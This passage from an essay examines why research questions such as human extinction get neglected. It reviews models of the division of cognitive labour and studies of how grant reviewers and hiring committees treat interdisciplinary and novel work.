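The first scientist to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, even if a rival was days behind. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains this apparently harsh custom as a way of allocating researchers among programmes for society's benefit. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, sets out the reasoning. A scientist who wants credit has to consider both how likely a programme is to succeed and how likely they are to get there first. The chance of success attracts people to the best programme, and competition within it drives some of them elsewhere.

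Strevens argues that the rule suits cases in which a second success adds little. Suppose that A and B in the worked example are independent routes to one answer, and that finding it twice is worth no more than finding it once. A success in B then counts only if A fails. With k = 0.05, the best split between A and B moves from 72:28 to about 94:6, and sending everyone to A lowers the chance of an answer by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Rewards that draw almost everyone to the favourite therefore do hardly any harm in this case. They do more harm when B is a separate question, so Strevens's argument defends how scientists race for a shared goal better than it defends how they choose their goals.

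Other philosophers doubt that the rule works as well as Strevens thinks, even in a race. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that the defence assumes a first result will hold up when others repeat it, though the rule gives people little reason to check. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, point out that news of a discovery takes time to spread. Credit for being first may therefore depend on how well connected the discoverer is, which would give people at the edge of a field less reason to take risks. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, adds that an invisible hand alone doesn't produce a good division of labour, because institutions inside and outside science affect what people work on.

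### Followers and mavericks

The researchers in Kitcher's model know the prospects of every programme and, as Weisberg notes, what everyone else is doing. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists who lack this knowledge. Currie drew on this kind of landscape model for his hot and cold searches. The landscape is a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square stands for one approach to a topic, which combines a question, instruments, analysis and background theory. The square's height is the significance of what a scientist using that approach would find. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills. Scientists start on the flat part and learn about the terrain by moving around or by seeing where others have been.

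In Weisberg and Muldoon's simulation, scientists called "followers" move to neighbouring squares that others have already visited, if those squares are higher, while "mavericks" prefer squares that nobody has visited. Ten followers never found both summits in 100 runs, but ten mavericks did so in 99 per cent of them. A population of 400 followers explored 17 per cent of the squares on the hills, and 400 mavericks explored 90 per cent. Adding ten mavericks to the 400 followers raised the followers' share to 28 per cent, and Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks lead stuck followers to better ground. They thought that being a maverick probably costs more, so the best community would have many followers and a few mavericks. If they are right, a discipline can let most of its members do conventional work as long as it keeps some mavericks.

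Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that the computer code didn't match the published rules. The followers' code used "greater than or equal to" where it should have used "greater than", so on flat ground a follower moved back and forth between two equally good squares for ever. The control scientists stood still 98 per cent of the time on flat ground. With the code repaired, ten followers found both summits in 79 per cent of runs, slightly more often than ten mavericks (75 per cent), and the controls always found them. Mavericks also no longer helped followers explore. A hundred followers explored 23 per cent of the hills on their own and 21 per cent when 50 mavericks joined them.

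Alexander and colleagues also tried more rugged landscapes, in which the value of changing one belief depends on a scientist's other beliefs. Learning from others sped up progress on smooth landscapes but made no difference on highly rugged ones, since a change that helps one scientist may not help another. They conclude that the value of dividing labour depends on the shape of the landscape, which nobody knows for real research. They don't deny that diversity can help, but they argue that Weisberg and Muldoon haven't shown it.

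Weisberg and Muldoon's own results imply that everyone should be a maverick, which Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributes to implausible modelling choices. In her alternative model, a community does benefit when some scientists look for new approaches and others work through known ones, but only if scientists can change approach fairly easily and know about work unlike their own. Disciplines make both harder, so a division of labour that works well within a field could still fail for questions that lie between fields.

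Scientists can also share too much information. Weisberg describes simulations by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which groups of ten scientists test rival hypotheses, such as whether acid or bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Scientists who heard from only a few colleagues reached the truth more often than those who heard from everyone, although the fully connected groups were about five times faster when they succeeded. Polanyi wanted scientists' overlapping judgements to produce agreement across science, but Zollman's result suggests that well-connected experts may sometimes agree too early on the wrong answer.

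These models are useful mainly for showing that honest, capable researchers can be right to leave a question unstudied, and that selfish researchers can divide their work better than truth-seekers who all pick the method most likely to succeed. But nobody has measured k for research on human extinction, or knows its ceiling. Kitcher defends the assumption of known probabilities as a tidy version of the rough judgements scientists already make about which methods have too many people working on them. That defence is reasonable for two established methods in chemistry, but much less so for a question on which no method has a track record.

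The simulations also leave out a lot that bears on neglect. A landscape covers a single topic, about the size of a specialised conference, and its scientists can move freely and always learn the true value of the square they visit. Alexander and colleagues point out that mavericks could do badly if scientists made mistakes, because mavericks would avoid a good approach that an earlier visitor had wrongly judged worthless. Price describes something similar in cold fusion, where he thinks early failures discouraged people from looking again. None of these models includes departments, job markets or the years a chemist would need to become competent in economics. Kitcher mentions retraining as an obstacle to moving people between fields but leaves it for later work.

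### What would support the judgement view

If expert judgement explains neglect, experts who examine a neglected question should usually conclude, for reasons they can explain, that it is unimportant or, as Medawar would expect, that they see no way to make progress on it. A survey could help test this by asking them separately whether the question is important, whether they know of a method, and whether they would work on it if money and reputation were no concern. If a biologist thinks the question is important but knows of no method and would not work on it, that is evidence for Medawar's explanation. Answering yes to all three while working on something else is evidence for the institutional view. If expert judgement is the cause, company laboratories and wealthy amateurs should avoid the question about as much as universities do, even though they don't need a journal's approval.

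If neglect reflects expert judgement, researchers should also move into a neglected question when a new instrument, body of data or theory gives them a way to work on it, and not merely when money arrives. Testing this requires knowing the order of events, because funders also respond to promising results, and a grant that follows a discovery can look like the cause of later work. Polanyi's adsorption theory partly fits the prediction, because chemists did return to it, but only many years after London had supplied the missing explanation.

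Looking back at which neglected ideas turned out well is a less reliable test of expert judgement. People remember continental drift and forget the hundreds of theories that experts rightly rejected, which makes experts look worse than they were. But an idea that nobody pursued had no chance to succeed, so it never appears among experts' known mistakes.

The judgement view is most convincing when experts have some basis for their opinion. The physicists who dismissed Rayleigh's result hadn't repeated his experiment, but they knew a great deal about hydrogen atoms, and the result clashed with what they knew. An expert asked about human extinction may dismiss the subject just as quickly with no comparable body of results to go on. Whatever weight that dismissal deserves as evidence, it is a weaker example of expert judgement than Polanyi's.

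## Whether grant reviewers penalise proposals that cross fields

Grant applications are a good test of the institutional view's prediction about cross-field work, because funders keep records of the proposals they reject. But the records don't show how good those proposals were, so a lower success rate for cross-field work could mean that reviewers are prejudiced against it or that they can tell it is weaker.

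### Success rates in Australia

Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme between 2010 and 2014. The programme funds basic research across the arts, humanities and sciences through one annual competition, although most medical research has a separate scheme. Earlier work had mostly relied on samples or on lists of successful proposals, which can't show success rates.

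The three biologists adapted their measure of interdisciplinarity from ecology. Applicants to the programme choose from 1,238 codes for fields of research and state what percentage of the project belongs to each. The codes form a tree, like a family tree of species. For example, phylogeny belongs to evolutionary biology, which belongs to the biological sciences. Ecologists measure the diversity of wildlife in a conservation area with a formula that gives a higher value when the species are present in similar numbers and only distantly related. Bromham and colleagues applied this formula to research codes and called the result interdisciplinary distance. It is 0 for a project with one code and near 1 for a project divided equally between very different fields, so a biologist's project with an artist scores higher than a biochemist's with a geneticist. The measure doesn't depend on applicants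 calling their work interdisciplinary, which some may do only when they think it will help.

Success fell as distance rose. The fitted line is

ln(odds of success) = −1.355 − 0.403 × distance,

where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The slope of −0.40 is easier to understand as a change in success rates. The line gives a rate of 20.5 per cent at a distance of 0, 17.4 per cent at 0.5 and 14.7 per cent at the maximum of 1. The most interdisciplinary proposals were thus about 28 per cent less likely to succeed than the narrowest. On average, an applicant who kept trying would need about seven attempts to win a grant instead of about five.

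Bromham and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The slope was almost the same (−0.39) after they allowed for the type of university. Large teams don't explain the lower success, since proposals with more lead investigators did slightly better. Crossing fields also went with lower success in nearly all of the 22 broad divisions. If a project that combined two fields simply did about as well as their average, crossing fields would instead have helped applicants from the less successful fields and hurt those from the more successful ones.

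They could not rule out that interdisciplinary proposals are, on average, worse than narrow ones. They note that researchers from different fields need time to develop a shared language and a common view of the problem, so their proposals may be less focused. Such projects may also produce fewer papers, or results that funders don't count, such as new collaborations. Studies disagree on whether interdisciplinary research has more influence in the long run. A defender of expert judgement could therefore accept the paper's numbers and still argue that reviewers judged the proposals fairly.

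### Funding without disciplinary panels

Most funders sort proposals by discipline. A physicist and a chemist with a joint project have to send it to the physics or chemistry panel, where it competes with proposals that fit the panel better. Seeber suggests in *Not the Uglier Version of Anyone* that panels may then see it as an inferior version of an ordinary physics or chemistry proposal, but says nobody is sure of the mechanism.

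The European funder COST (European Cooperation in Science and Technology) pays for international research networks and puts all its proposals in one pool. Applicants name up to five research areas, which COST uses to find reviewers with matching expertise. Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo (2022), in *Conditions that do or do not disadvantage interdisciplinary research proposals*, studied 1,928 proposals to COST from 2015 to 2017, with 5,330 evaluations by 3,050 reviewers. Interdisciplinarity had a negligible and statistically insignificant effect on a proposal's evaluation, across scientific fields and regardless of the reviewers' expertise. There was no sign of "turf wars" between disciplines.

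The contrast with Australia suggests that the penalty depends on how funders organise reviewing. If cross-field proposals were generally worse, COST's reviewers should have noticed too. But COST applications propose networks, which may benefit more than experiments do from a wide mix of disciplines. Seeber accepts that the result might not hold for schemes that fund individuals or small teams. A proper test would have one funder send the same proposals both to disciplinary panels and to matched reviewers.

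### How a panel can produce a penalty

For *Understanding conservatism in grant peer review* (2025), Kristin Oxley of the Research Council of Norway observed 75 panels over three years and interviewed 82 of their members, in eight competitions run by five national, Nordic and European funders. Panellists tended to pay more attention to a proposal's faults than to its potential, and to prefer safe results to uncertain ones. Discussion usually strengthened both tendencies. Funders' instructions made matters worse when they reserved the top score for proposals without faults. Low success rates did too, because panellists who could fund only a few proposals came to see their task as finding reasons to reject the rest.

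Cross-field work probably suffers more from all this, though none of it is aimed at such work. A proposal that uses methods from three fields gives specialists more to fault, and its results are usually harder to predict. In a second paper, *Partial and particularistic*, Oxley (2025) considers interdisciplinary proposals directly and finds that individual panellists tend towards cognitive particularism, a preference for work that resembles their own. Panel discussion and the way funders organise reviews can reinforce this preference. If a proposal combines chemistry and history, a panellist who prefers chemistry may mark down the history, and one who prefers history may mark down the chemistry.

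Panels also have benefits. Oxley (2025) reports in *Meetings that matter* that panellists read proposals more systematically when they know they will discuss them with colleagues whose respect they value, and that discussion lets them check one another's assessments. A funder that dropped meetings might lose these benefits. Oxley's work explains how a penalty for crossing fields could arise, but observing meetings can't show how large it is.

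Specialists may also be unable to judge the most important part of a cross-field project. In *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, a reply to the Australian findings, Bammer (2016) argues that researchers trained in one discipline may be ill-equipped to assess how a project will combine different kinds of knowledge. In *How qualitative criteria can improve the assessment process of interdisciplinary research proposals*, Schölvinck, Uygun-Tunç and colleagues (2024) tried to help panellists by giving them explicit criteria for this. Members of a Dutch panel reassessed four proposals using the criteria, which they found clarified what each person meant by interdisciplinary research and improved the discussion. But all four proposals had already won grants, so the exercise couldn't show whether the criteria would save good proposals from rejection.

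UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, ran a pilot competition for interdisciplinary projects and trained assessors from many fields to judge them. *Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme* (Davé, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pilot funded 68 projects in two rounds, including one on economic models that would give early warning of climate tipping points. UKRI calls the scheme highly effective in the foreword, but also says that it won't continue in its current form. UKRI helped to write the evaluation, so its praise is weak evidence. Its admission that standard peer review has trouble with such proposals is stronger evidence, because it distributes much of its money that way.

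### Long-run funding in Britain

British researchers who cross fields seem to win more funding in the long run. Each of the country's seven research councils covers a group of disciplines, so winning grants from more than one is a rough sign of working across fields. The share of researchers with grants from more than one council rose from about 17 per cent in 2006 to 26 per cent in 2018. The councils' records, which cover 44,419 grants, allow a comparison of 709 pairs of lead researchers with similar careers between 2006 and 2010. In each pair, one had money from several councils and the other from only one. Over the next eight years, those with several funders won more grants and more money. In a separate set of 958 pairs, researchers with several funders published about as many papers as those with one but received fewer citations, at least within five years.

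This doesn't contradict the Australian result, because the British records contain no rejected proposals. Somebody whose proposals are 28 per cent less likely to succeed can win as many grants by submitting about 39 per cent more of them, and people whose work suits two councils may have more competitions to enter. The records also leave out most researchers who failed to establish themselves, because the councils usually require a lead researcher to hold a permanent post. They show that people can cross fields and have successful careers in British science, but not how many people failed to have one because they crossed fields.

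### An experiment with reviewers

Only an experiment can separate the effect of the reviewer from the quality of the proposal. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran one as part of a real competition at an American medical school, which attracted 150 short proposals about diseases of the hormone system. The team recruited 142 accomplished medical researchers, about two-thirds of whom had never published on these diseases, and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 pairs of reviewer and proposal. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals and didn't talk to one another.

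Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each proposal was to a reviewer's own work by comparing the subject keywords that librarians attach to medical research. Greater closeness lowered the score. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant, a substantial gap given that the standard deviation of all the scores was 2.6. Because reviewers were randomly assigned to proposals, differences in quality can't explain this. Rivalry is also an unlikely explanation, since scores fell steadily with closeness instead of dropping sharply for direct competitors. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more faults.

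This is hard to reconcile with cognitive particularism. Boudreau and colleagues discuss a study of the NIH by the economist Danielle Li, who found that committees favoured applicants who had cited committee members. But these committees knew the applicants' names and decided together, so they may have been favouring people they knew more than subjects they liked.

The experiment also counts against the idea that unfamiliarity alone makes reviewers harsh, since the outsiders were more generous. A cross-field proposal might even gain from having reviewers who each know only part of it. But the participants were all medical researchers at one university, and Boudreau and colleagues liken the intellectual distances between them to those between subfields. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how an epidemiologist would score a proposal that depends on moral philosophy.

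### Novel proposals

Boudreau and colleagues also found that reviewers gave lower scores to novel proposals, meaning those with many pairs of keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points or so lower on the ten-point scale than the least novel. Most of that difference came from the most novel fifth. Among the more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score.

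This result is much less secure than the one about closeness. Boudreau and colleagues could assign reviewers at random but could not assign novelty, so they had to adjust statistically for other differences between proposals. They had the necessary information for only 689 reviewer-proposal pairs, covering roughly 50 proposals, and adjusted for a long list of features that included individual keywords. Without adjustments, the penalty shrinks to a quarter of a point and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They reply that adding more adjustments generally makes the penalty larger, which suggests that the adjustments are removing distortions. They also admit that very novel projects may have worse prospects on average.

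A larger dataset shows no penalty. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, studied 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, which accepted about one in six. They measured novelty by how unusual a proposal's combination of references was, and found no association with funding. A preference for conventional ideas should produce a negative association, so their claim that this result supports the view that funders select conventional ideas seems too strong. The result does suggest that a funder looking for new ideas gave novel proposals no advantage.

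Peng and colleagues mainly studied promotional words such as "unique" and "revolutionary", which make up about 1 per cent of the words in a typical proposal. After they allowed for the applicant's record and other features, an increase of one percentage point in that share was associated with 46 per cent higher odds of success. The narrowest Australian proposals had about 50 per cent higher odds than the most interdisciplinary ones. The funders were different and neither figure proves a cause, but the whole range of interdisciplinarity seems to matter about as much as doubling the usual share of promotional words.

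If reviewers hold novel proposals to a higher standard, the novel proposals they fund should be unusually good, and the researchers behind them should do well afterwards. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes*, compared the novelty of 8,715 education projects that the US National Science Foundation funded between 1990 and 2020 with their leaders' later publications. Novelty was only weakly and inconsistently linked to how many papers the leaders published and how often others cited them. This gives no sign of a higher standard, but citations are a poor measure of work whose value takes years to show, and the study wasn't designed to test reviewers.

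### Proposals that nobody submits

All of these records cover only submitted proposals, so they miss projects that researchers hold back because they expect rejection. Bromham and colleagues note that a funder's reputation for bias can discourage interdisciplinary applications. Journal acceptance rates also leave out papers that researchers never wrote.

Suppose 100 researchers have cross-field projects, 100 have conventional ones, and all the projects are equally good. If everyone with a conventional project applies, they win about 20 grants at the Australian rate of 20.5 per cent. If only 20 of the cross-field researchers apply, they win about three at the lower rate of 14.7 per cent. The funder would see a gap of about six percentage points in success rates, but cross-field researchers would have about 17 fewer grants. Reviewers' scores would account for only about one of those, and the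 rest would be lost because 80 researchers didn't apply.

Researchers' decisions about whether to submit cross-field proposals can also distort the measured penalty in either direction. If only the strongest cross-field researchers apply, their proposals will be better than average and the records will understate any bias. If the strongest researchers switch to conventional projects because they can easily win money for them, the records will overstate it. Similarly, COST's equal treatment of the proposals it received does not show how many researchers never considered applying.

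Researchers may also fear reviewers more than they need to. An applicant who submits five of the narrowest proposals to the Australian programme has about a 32 per cent chance of having all five rejected, compared with about 45 per cent for five of the most interdisciplinary. Five rejections in a row are common either way, so someone who already suspects reviewers of prejudice could easily take bad luck as proof. Researchers also abandon many rejected projects, between a third and a half according to a 1990 estimate cited by Boudreau and colleagues.

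The best-known evidence on what scientists would rather study comes from Fast Grants, a private programme that began funding COVID-19 research in April 2020. In the online magazine Future (2021), its founders describe a survey that asked recipients what they would do if they could spend their existing funding without restrictions. They found that 78 per cent would change their research programme "a lot" and 81 per cent thought their research would become more ambitious. Another 62 per cent said they would work outside their usual field, and 44 per cent would pursue more hypotheses that others think unlikely. The founders conclude that scientists are conservative because of the funding system, not by choice.

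The survey suggests that funders' records miss a lot of work that scientists would like to do. But the founders don't report how many people responded, and they surveyed only people their own programme had funded, who may be unusually impatient with ordinary grants. Respondents may also have overstated how ambitious they would be. And work outside one's usual field could mean a virologist taking up immunology, which is a much smaller change than taking up the study of human extinction.

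Other evidence suggests that modest reforms would change less. In a nationally representative survey, academics considered hypothetical grants that varied at random in size and length. Overall, the design of the grant made little difference to research strategy. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not academics without tenure. The Fast Grants question was about removing all restrictions, which is a much bigger change. But if job security matters as much as the tenure result suggests, freedom to spend grant money as they choose might still not persuade junior researchers to take up strange questions.

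### Whether the penalty could empty a subject

On its own, a 28 per cent lower success rate would reduce 100 grants to 72, and it would take about 14 such penalties in succession to reduce them to one. A researcher who needed three grants in a row to build a career on a cross-field subject would have about 37 per cent of the usual chance. That is a serious handicap, but it would still leave a noticeable literature.

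Researchers can choose their subjects, however, so even a small disadvantage may drive some of them away from a question. In Philip Kitcher's model of selfish researchers, competition stops it from driving all of them away. Suppose that 100 researchers choose between two equally promising questions, and that the credit for success on the second is 28 per cent lower because grants are harder to win. Without the penalty, they would divide evenly. With it, about 61 would choose the first question if effort pays off fairly quickly (k = 0.05), and about 70 if it pays off more slowly (k = 0.02).

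The penalty matters more when a question was already unpromising. With k at 0.05, selfish researchers ignore the second question if its best possible chance of success is less than about 20 per cent of the first's. The penalty raises that threshold to about 28 per cent, so questions that fall between the two thresholds lose all their researchers. Biased reviewing could therefore leave a question that few people wanted to study with no researchers, but it would rarely do this to a promising one.

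Interdisciplinary research in general is also common. Between 2006 and 2018, 44 per cent of the British research councils' projects involved at least two subjects, going by the councils' own subject labels. Crossing fields therefore can't be the only thing that keeps people away from the question of human extinction.

Novelty is a better explanation if Boudreau and colleagues are right. A penalty of 2.7 points out of ten would rule out almost any proposal in a competition that funds one in six. But that estimate depends on about 50 proposals and heavy statistical adjustment, and the much larger Danish data show no penalty.

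The remaining possibility is that researchers decide not to apply. This could in principle remove nearly all the work on a question, though nobody has measured it for the questions that matter here. The penalties in these studies are too small to explain an effect that large. An applicant who expects a 15 per cent chance of success instead of 20 has little reason to abandon a question they think important. An applicant who expects the panel to find the question ridiculous has a much better reason, and then even a funder with fair reviewers would never receive the proposal. Money set aside for a subject, such as the 2015 grants for AI safety, reduces that fear because applicants know that the funder already takes the question seriously.

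## Whether careers suffer from cross-field or speculative work

Researchers can lose a job by choosing the wrong subject, whereas a rejected grant proposal loses them only a few months of work. If crossing fields or taking up speculative questions shortens careers, few people will remain to study such questions, even if grant panels treat them fairly. The evidence on cross-field work includes publication and employment records for hundreds of thousands of people. The evidence on speculative work is thinner because no database labels papers as speculative.

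### How long interdisciplinary researchers keep publishing

*Slow convergence* (Berkes, Marion and colleagues, 2024) followed 154,021 people who earned PhDs in biomedical fields between 1970 and 2013. It sorted each paper's references into 14 broad disciplines and scored the paper by the share outside its most common discipline. A paper with 30 references to one discipline and 10 to others scores 0.25. A researcher's starting score is the median score of the papers they published from five years before the PhD to one year after it. A career counts as over when the researcher publishes nothing for five years.

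Half of the most interdisciplinary 1 per cent of researchers had stopped publishing about eight years after the PhD. Among researchers with moderate scores, from the 10th to the 75th percentile counting from the top, it took more than 20 years for half to stop. The rest of the top 10 per cent also stopped sooner than the moderate group. Berkes and colleagues point out that researchers who took a temporary research post after the PhD may be approaching a tenure review, the decision on a permanent job, at around eight years.

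Berkes and colleagues found that an author's more interdisciplinary papers were less likely to flop than the same author's other papers. They count a paper as a flop if it received 11 citations or fewer, as about a quarter did. An interdisciplinarity score one standard deviation higher lowered the chance of a flop by about 2.4 percentage points. Most of that difference came from papers that cited only one discipline, which flopped far more often than the rest. Among papers that cited more than one, a higher score made less than a percentage point of difference.

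### Penalty or choice

These records contain only publications, so we can't use them to tell a biologist who chose to join a drug company from one who couldn't find a university post. Kniffin, Hanks and colleagues (2020), in *Dissertators with Distantly Related Foci Face Divergent Near-Term Outcomes*, used a survey of nearly everyone who earned an American doctorate between 2001 and 2016. Of those with interdisciplinary dissertations, 14.8 per cent went into industry, compared with 17.4 per cent of the others. Interdisciplinary graduates therefore don't seem to be leaving for industry at a higher rate, at least not straight after the PhD.

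Interdisciplinary graduates also earned less in their first year, even after Kniffin and colleagues adjusted for field and background. In the unadjusted averages, people who had combined neighbouring subjects, such as two kinds of engineering, earned less than single-subject graduates and more often took temporary postdoctoral posts (51.9 per cent against 41.4). But people who had combined distant subjects, such as chemistry and biotechnology, earned about as much as single-subject graduates and took postdoctoral posts about as often. If departments penalised people for working outside their field, as the institutional view holds, those who combined distant subjects should have done worst.

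The least interdisciplinary quarter of biomedical researchers also stopped publishing sooner than those in the middle, which a penalty for crossing fields can't explain. Part of the reason may be how the scores are calculated. Each researcher's score is the median of their early papers' scores, so someone with one early paper gets that paper's score, while the median of ten papers will usually be moderate. Both extremes will therefore include many people who had published very little, and they are more likely to leave research for reasons unrelated to crossing fields. The comparison of eight years with 20 doesn't adjust for this, so the true gap may be much smaller.

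Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, studied 32,977 academics who earned PhDs between 2005 and 2018 and found tenure-track jobs at American universities. They scored interdisciplinarity from 0 to 1, giving more weight to references from distant fields. An increase of 0.1 in the score was associated with 10 to 13 per cent lower odds of a job at a university in the top 5 per cent. This held in four of the five broad fields, all except mathematics and computing. It also held after adjusting for the rank of the PhD university, early publications and citations, and the supervisor's record.

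The disadvantage fell mainly on people who applied within the field of their PhD. Those who moved to a different field faced little or no disadvantage, and top universities hired slightly more of them than other universities did. An economist who has also learned some biology may therefore have trouble getting hired by the best economics departments without being worse off elsewhere.

Zheng and colleagues also found that, over the ten years after the PhD, the more interdisciplinary academics published more papers than their colleagues, and the advantage was larger at top universities. In biology and health, a 0.1 rise in the interdisciplinarity score was associated with 0.74 more papers by the tenth year at top universities and 0.28 more elsewhere. If departments had rejected interdisciplinary candidates because their work was worse, those they hired should have been no better than their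 colleagues. Their higher output suggests that departments held them to a higher standard.

That is reasonable evidence of a penalty, but it has weaknesses. Fields differ in how many papers people write, and the most interdisciplinary areas of biology may publish faster. The extra papers also received about as many citations each as anyone else's. And a department may have a decent reason to prefer less interdisciplinary candidates. Zheng and colleagues found that these recruits did work closer to that of their new colleagues, especially at highly ranked universities, and people can judge a candidate's work better when it resembles their own. Finally, the sample included only people who had found academic jobs, so it would exclude those a penalty hurt most.

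Researchers seem to adjust to whatever pressure exists. In the biomedical records, people who started out more interdisciplinary than average became less so, mostly in the first few years after the PhD, while people who started out narrow became broader. Berkes and colleagues found that interdisciplinary work has increased overall because established researchers are branching out, while newcomers are consistently narrower. This pattern fits the prediction that people with secure jobs take more risks, though people also learn more about other subjects as they get older. It also suggests that questions between fields get attention mainly from researchers fairly late in their careers.

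### Fewer papers and more citations

Scientists who cross fields also publish more slowly. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, a draft of an article that appeared in 2017, examined about 32,000 articles by 854 scientists at American research centres with ties to industry. A scientist at the 80th percentile of interdisciplinarity published 24 articles over a career and collected 297 citations, compared with 26 articles and 253 citations for one at the 20th percentile. Individual scientists also published less in the years when their work was more interdisciplinary, so the lower output doesn't just reflect differences between people.

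Leahey and colleagues found few signs that referees were responsible for the missing papers, as the institutional view would suggest. In two journals for which they had review times, interdisciplinary papers took no longer to review. Among working papers that scientists in the sample had posted online, those that later reached a journal were somewhat more interdisciplinary than those that didn't. Practice at working together did matter, since the loss of output shrank when the same co-authors collaborated repeatedly. Scientists who published separate papers in several disciplines, without mixing disciplines in any one paper, were more productive than average. Leahey (2017), in *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity*, concludes that the main hurdle is planning and carrying out the research.

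If so, much of the penalty is real and no reform of peer review would remove it. An institution can still make it worse by counting papers, because a hiring committee that sees 24 papers where it might have seen 26 doesn't know the work was harder. The gap is only about 8 per cent, however, and it comes from a sample of scientists who were older and more productive than most. It doesn't show how much crossing fields hurts someone who has published three papers and needs a job next year. The penalty also nearly disappeared in fields such as the life sciences, where mixing disciplines is normal.

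Leahey and colleagues describe interdisciplinary work as high-risk, with more hits and more flops, which seems to contradict Berkes and colleagues' finding of fewer flops in biomedicine. But Leahey and colleagues inferred the flops from a wider spread of citation counts, and a few very successful papers will widen the spread even if failures don't increase. Berkes and colleagues counted the little-cited papers directly, so their result is more reliable, at least for biomedicine.

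*The interdisciplinarity dilemma* (Fontana, Iori and colleagues, 2022) asks whether what helps a researcher's reputation also helps everyone else. The study compares articles by the same person, using 23,926 articles that 6,105 researchers at the University of Florida published between 2008 and 2013. It splits interdisciplinarity into variety (how many fields a paper cites), balance (how evenly it cites them) and disparity (how far apart the fields are). It measures the author's private benefit by a paper's citations over five years, and the public benefit by generality, which is high when those citations come from many different fields.

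Citing 10 per cent more fields went with about 5 per cent more citations and slightly higher generality, meaning that the citations came from a wider range of fields. Disparity among the cited fields lowered both. Balance, or drawing evenly on several fields, went with fewer citations but higher generality. Fontana and colleagues think balanced papers are cited less because they have no home audience that feels obliged to cite them.

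They estimate that a 10 per cent increase in balance reduces a paper's citations by 35 per cent. That seems too high, because their equation uses balance plus one, and a 10 per cent rise in that quantity would push the average paper past the maximum possible score. Raising balance itself by 10 per cent, from the average of 0.84 to 0.92, reduces citations by about 18 per cent and raises generality by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, from an average of 0.72. Generality is also a weak measure of public benefit, because a paper can be cited in ten fields and be no use to anyone outside a university.

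The disparity result matters more for neglected questions. A paper on surviving a nuclear winter might need atmospheric physics, crop science and the economics of trade, which are distant fields. Going by these results, it would get fewer citations than a narrower paper by the same author and would spread no further. Its author would have no reason to write it except caring about the answer for its own sake.

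In the same Florida records, researchers who cited more disciplines had lower wages but won more grants. Fontana and colleagues use this pattern to motivate their study and adjust only for academic age, so the lower wages may partly reflect which departments pay well.

### Research that outlasts a grant

Research within a single field can also be slow. An American assistant professor typically comes up for tenure in about the sixth year, and ordinary research grants last three to five years. A project with a 1 in 10 chance of producing its result in any given year has a 27 per cent chance of producing it within a three-year grant and a 47 per cent chance within six years. With an even chance each year, the six-year figure is 98 per cent. A young researcher could reasonably pick the faster project even if the slower one is worth several times as much.

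Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested what happens when funders wait longer. In the period they studied, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American charity, appointed biomedical scientists for five years at a time. It was lenient at the first review, let scientists change direction, and phased out funding for those it dropped. NIH grants were shorter, supported a project described in advance, and were hard to renew without results. In the example, two five-year appointments would give the slow project ten years and a 65 per cent chance.

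Because HHMI picks outstanding people, Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists it appointed in the mid-1990s with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They weighted the prizewinners so that their earlier records resembled those of the HHMI scientists, then compared how each group's output changed. HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by 39 per cent and the number in the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The appointed scientists also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before appointment. Scientists whose careers were simply improving shouldn't start failing more often, so the extra failures are the best sign that the funding led the HHMI scientists to take bigger risks.

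HHMI's selectors may still have spotted promise that the scientists' earlier records didn't show. The appointment also brings money, freedom and prestige, so the study can't separate out the effect of the longer horizon. The scientists were also established and worked in a well-funded field, whereas in the survey on hypothetical grants, longer grants didn't make academics without tenure any bolder.

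Some slow research survives on ordinary funding because it produces results along the way. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began growing 12 populations of the bacterium E. coli to watch them evolve. By 1991 he had published on the first 2,000 generations. The most famous result, a population that had evolved to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, took more than 30,000 generations to appear, and his team reported it in 2008. A project that yields nothing until the end can't sustain its funding this way.

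Patient funding would do less for papers about the distant future, because nobody could check their conclusions within ten years either.

### Work that looks untestable

Scientists often object to speculative papers because they can't be tested. This objection owes much to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in the 1930s that a scientific theory must rule out something people could in principle observe. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would refute it. Popper wanted to separate science from other kinds of thinking, but he didn't regard the rest as worthless. He thought that ideas that couldn't yet be tested could guide research for a long time, as the ancient idea of atoms did.

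Referees and hiring committees in many fields tend to ask for predictions that somebody can check soon with existing equipment. This saves a lot of time, since people can think up any number of untestable ideas, but it also rules out some claims that are falsifiable in Popper's sense.

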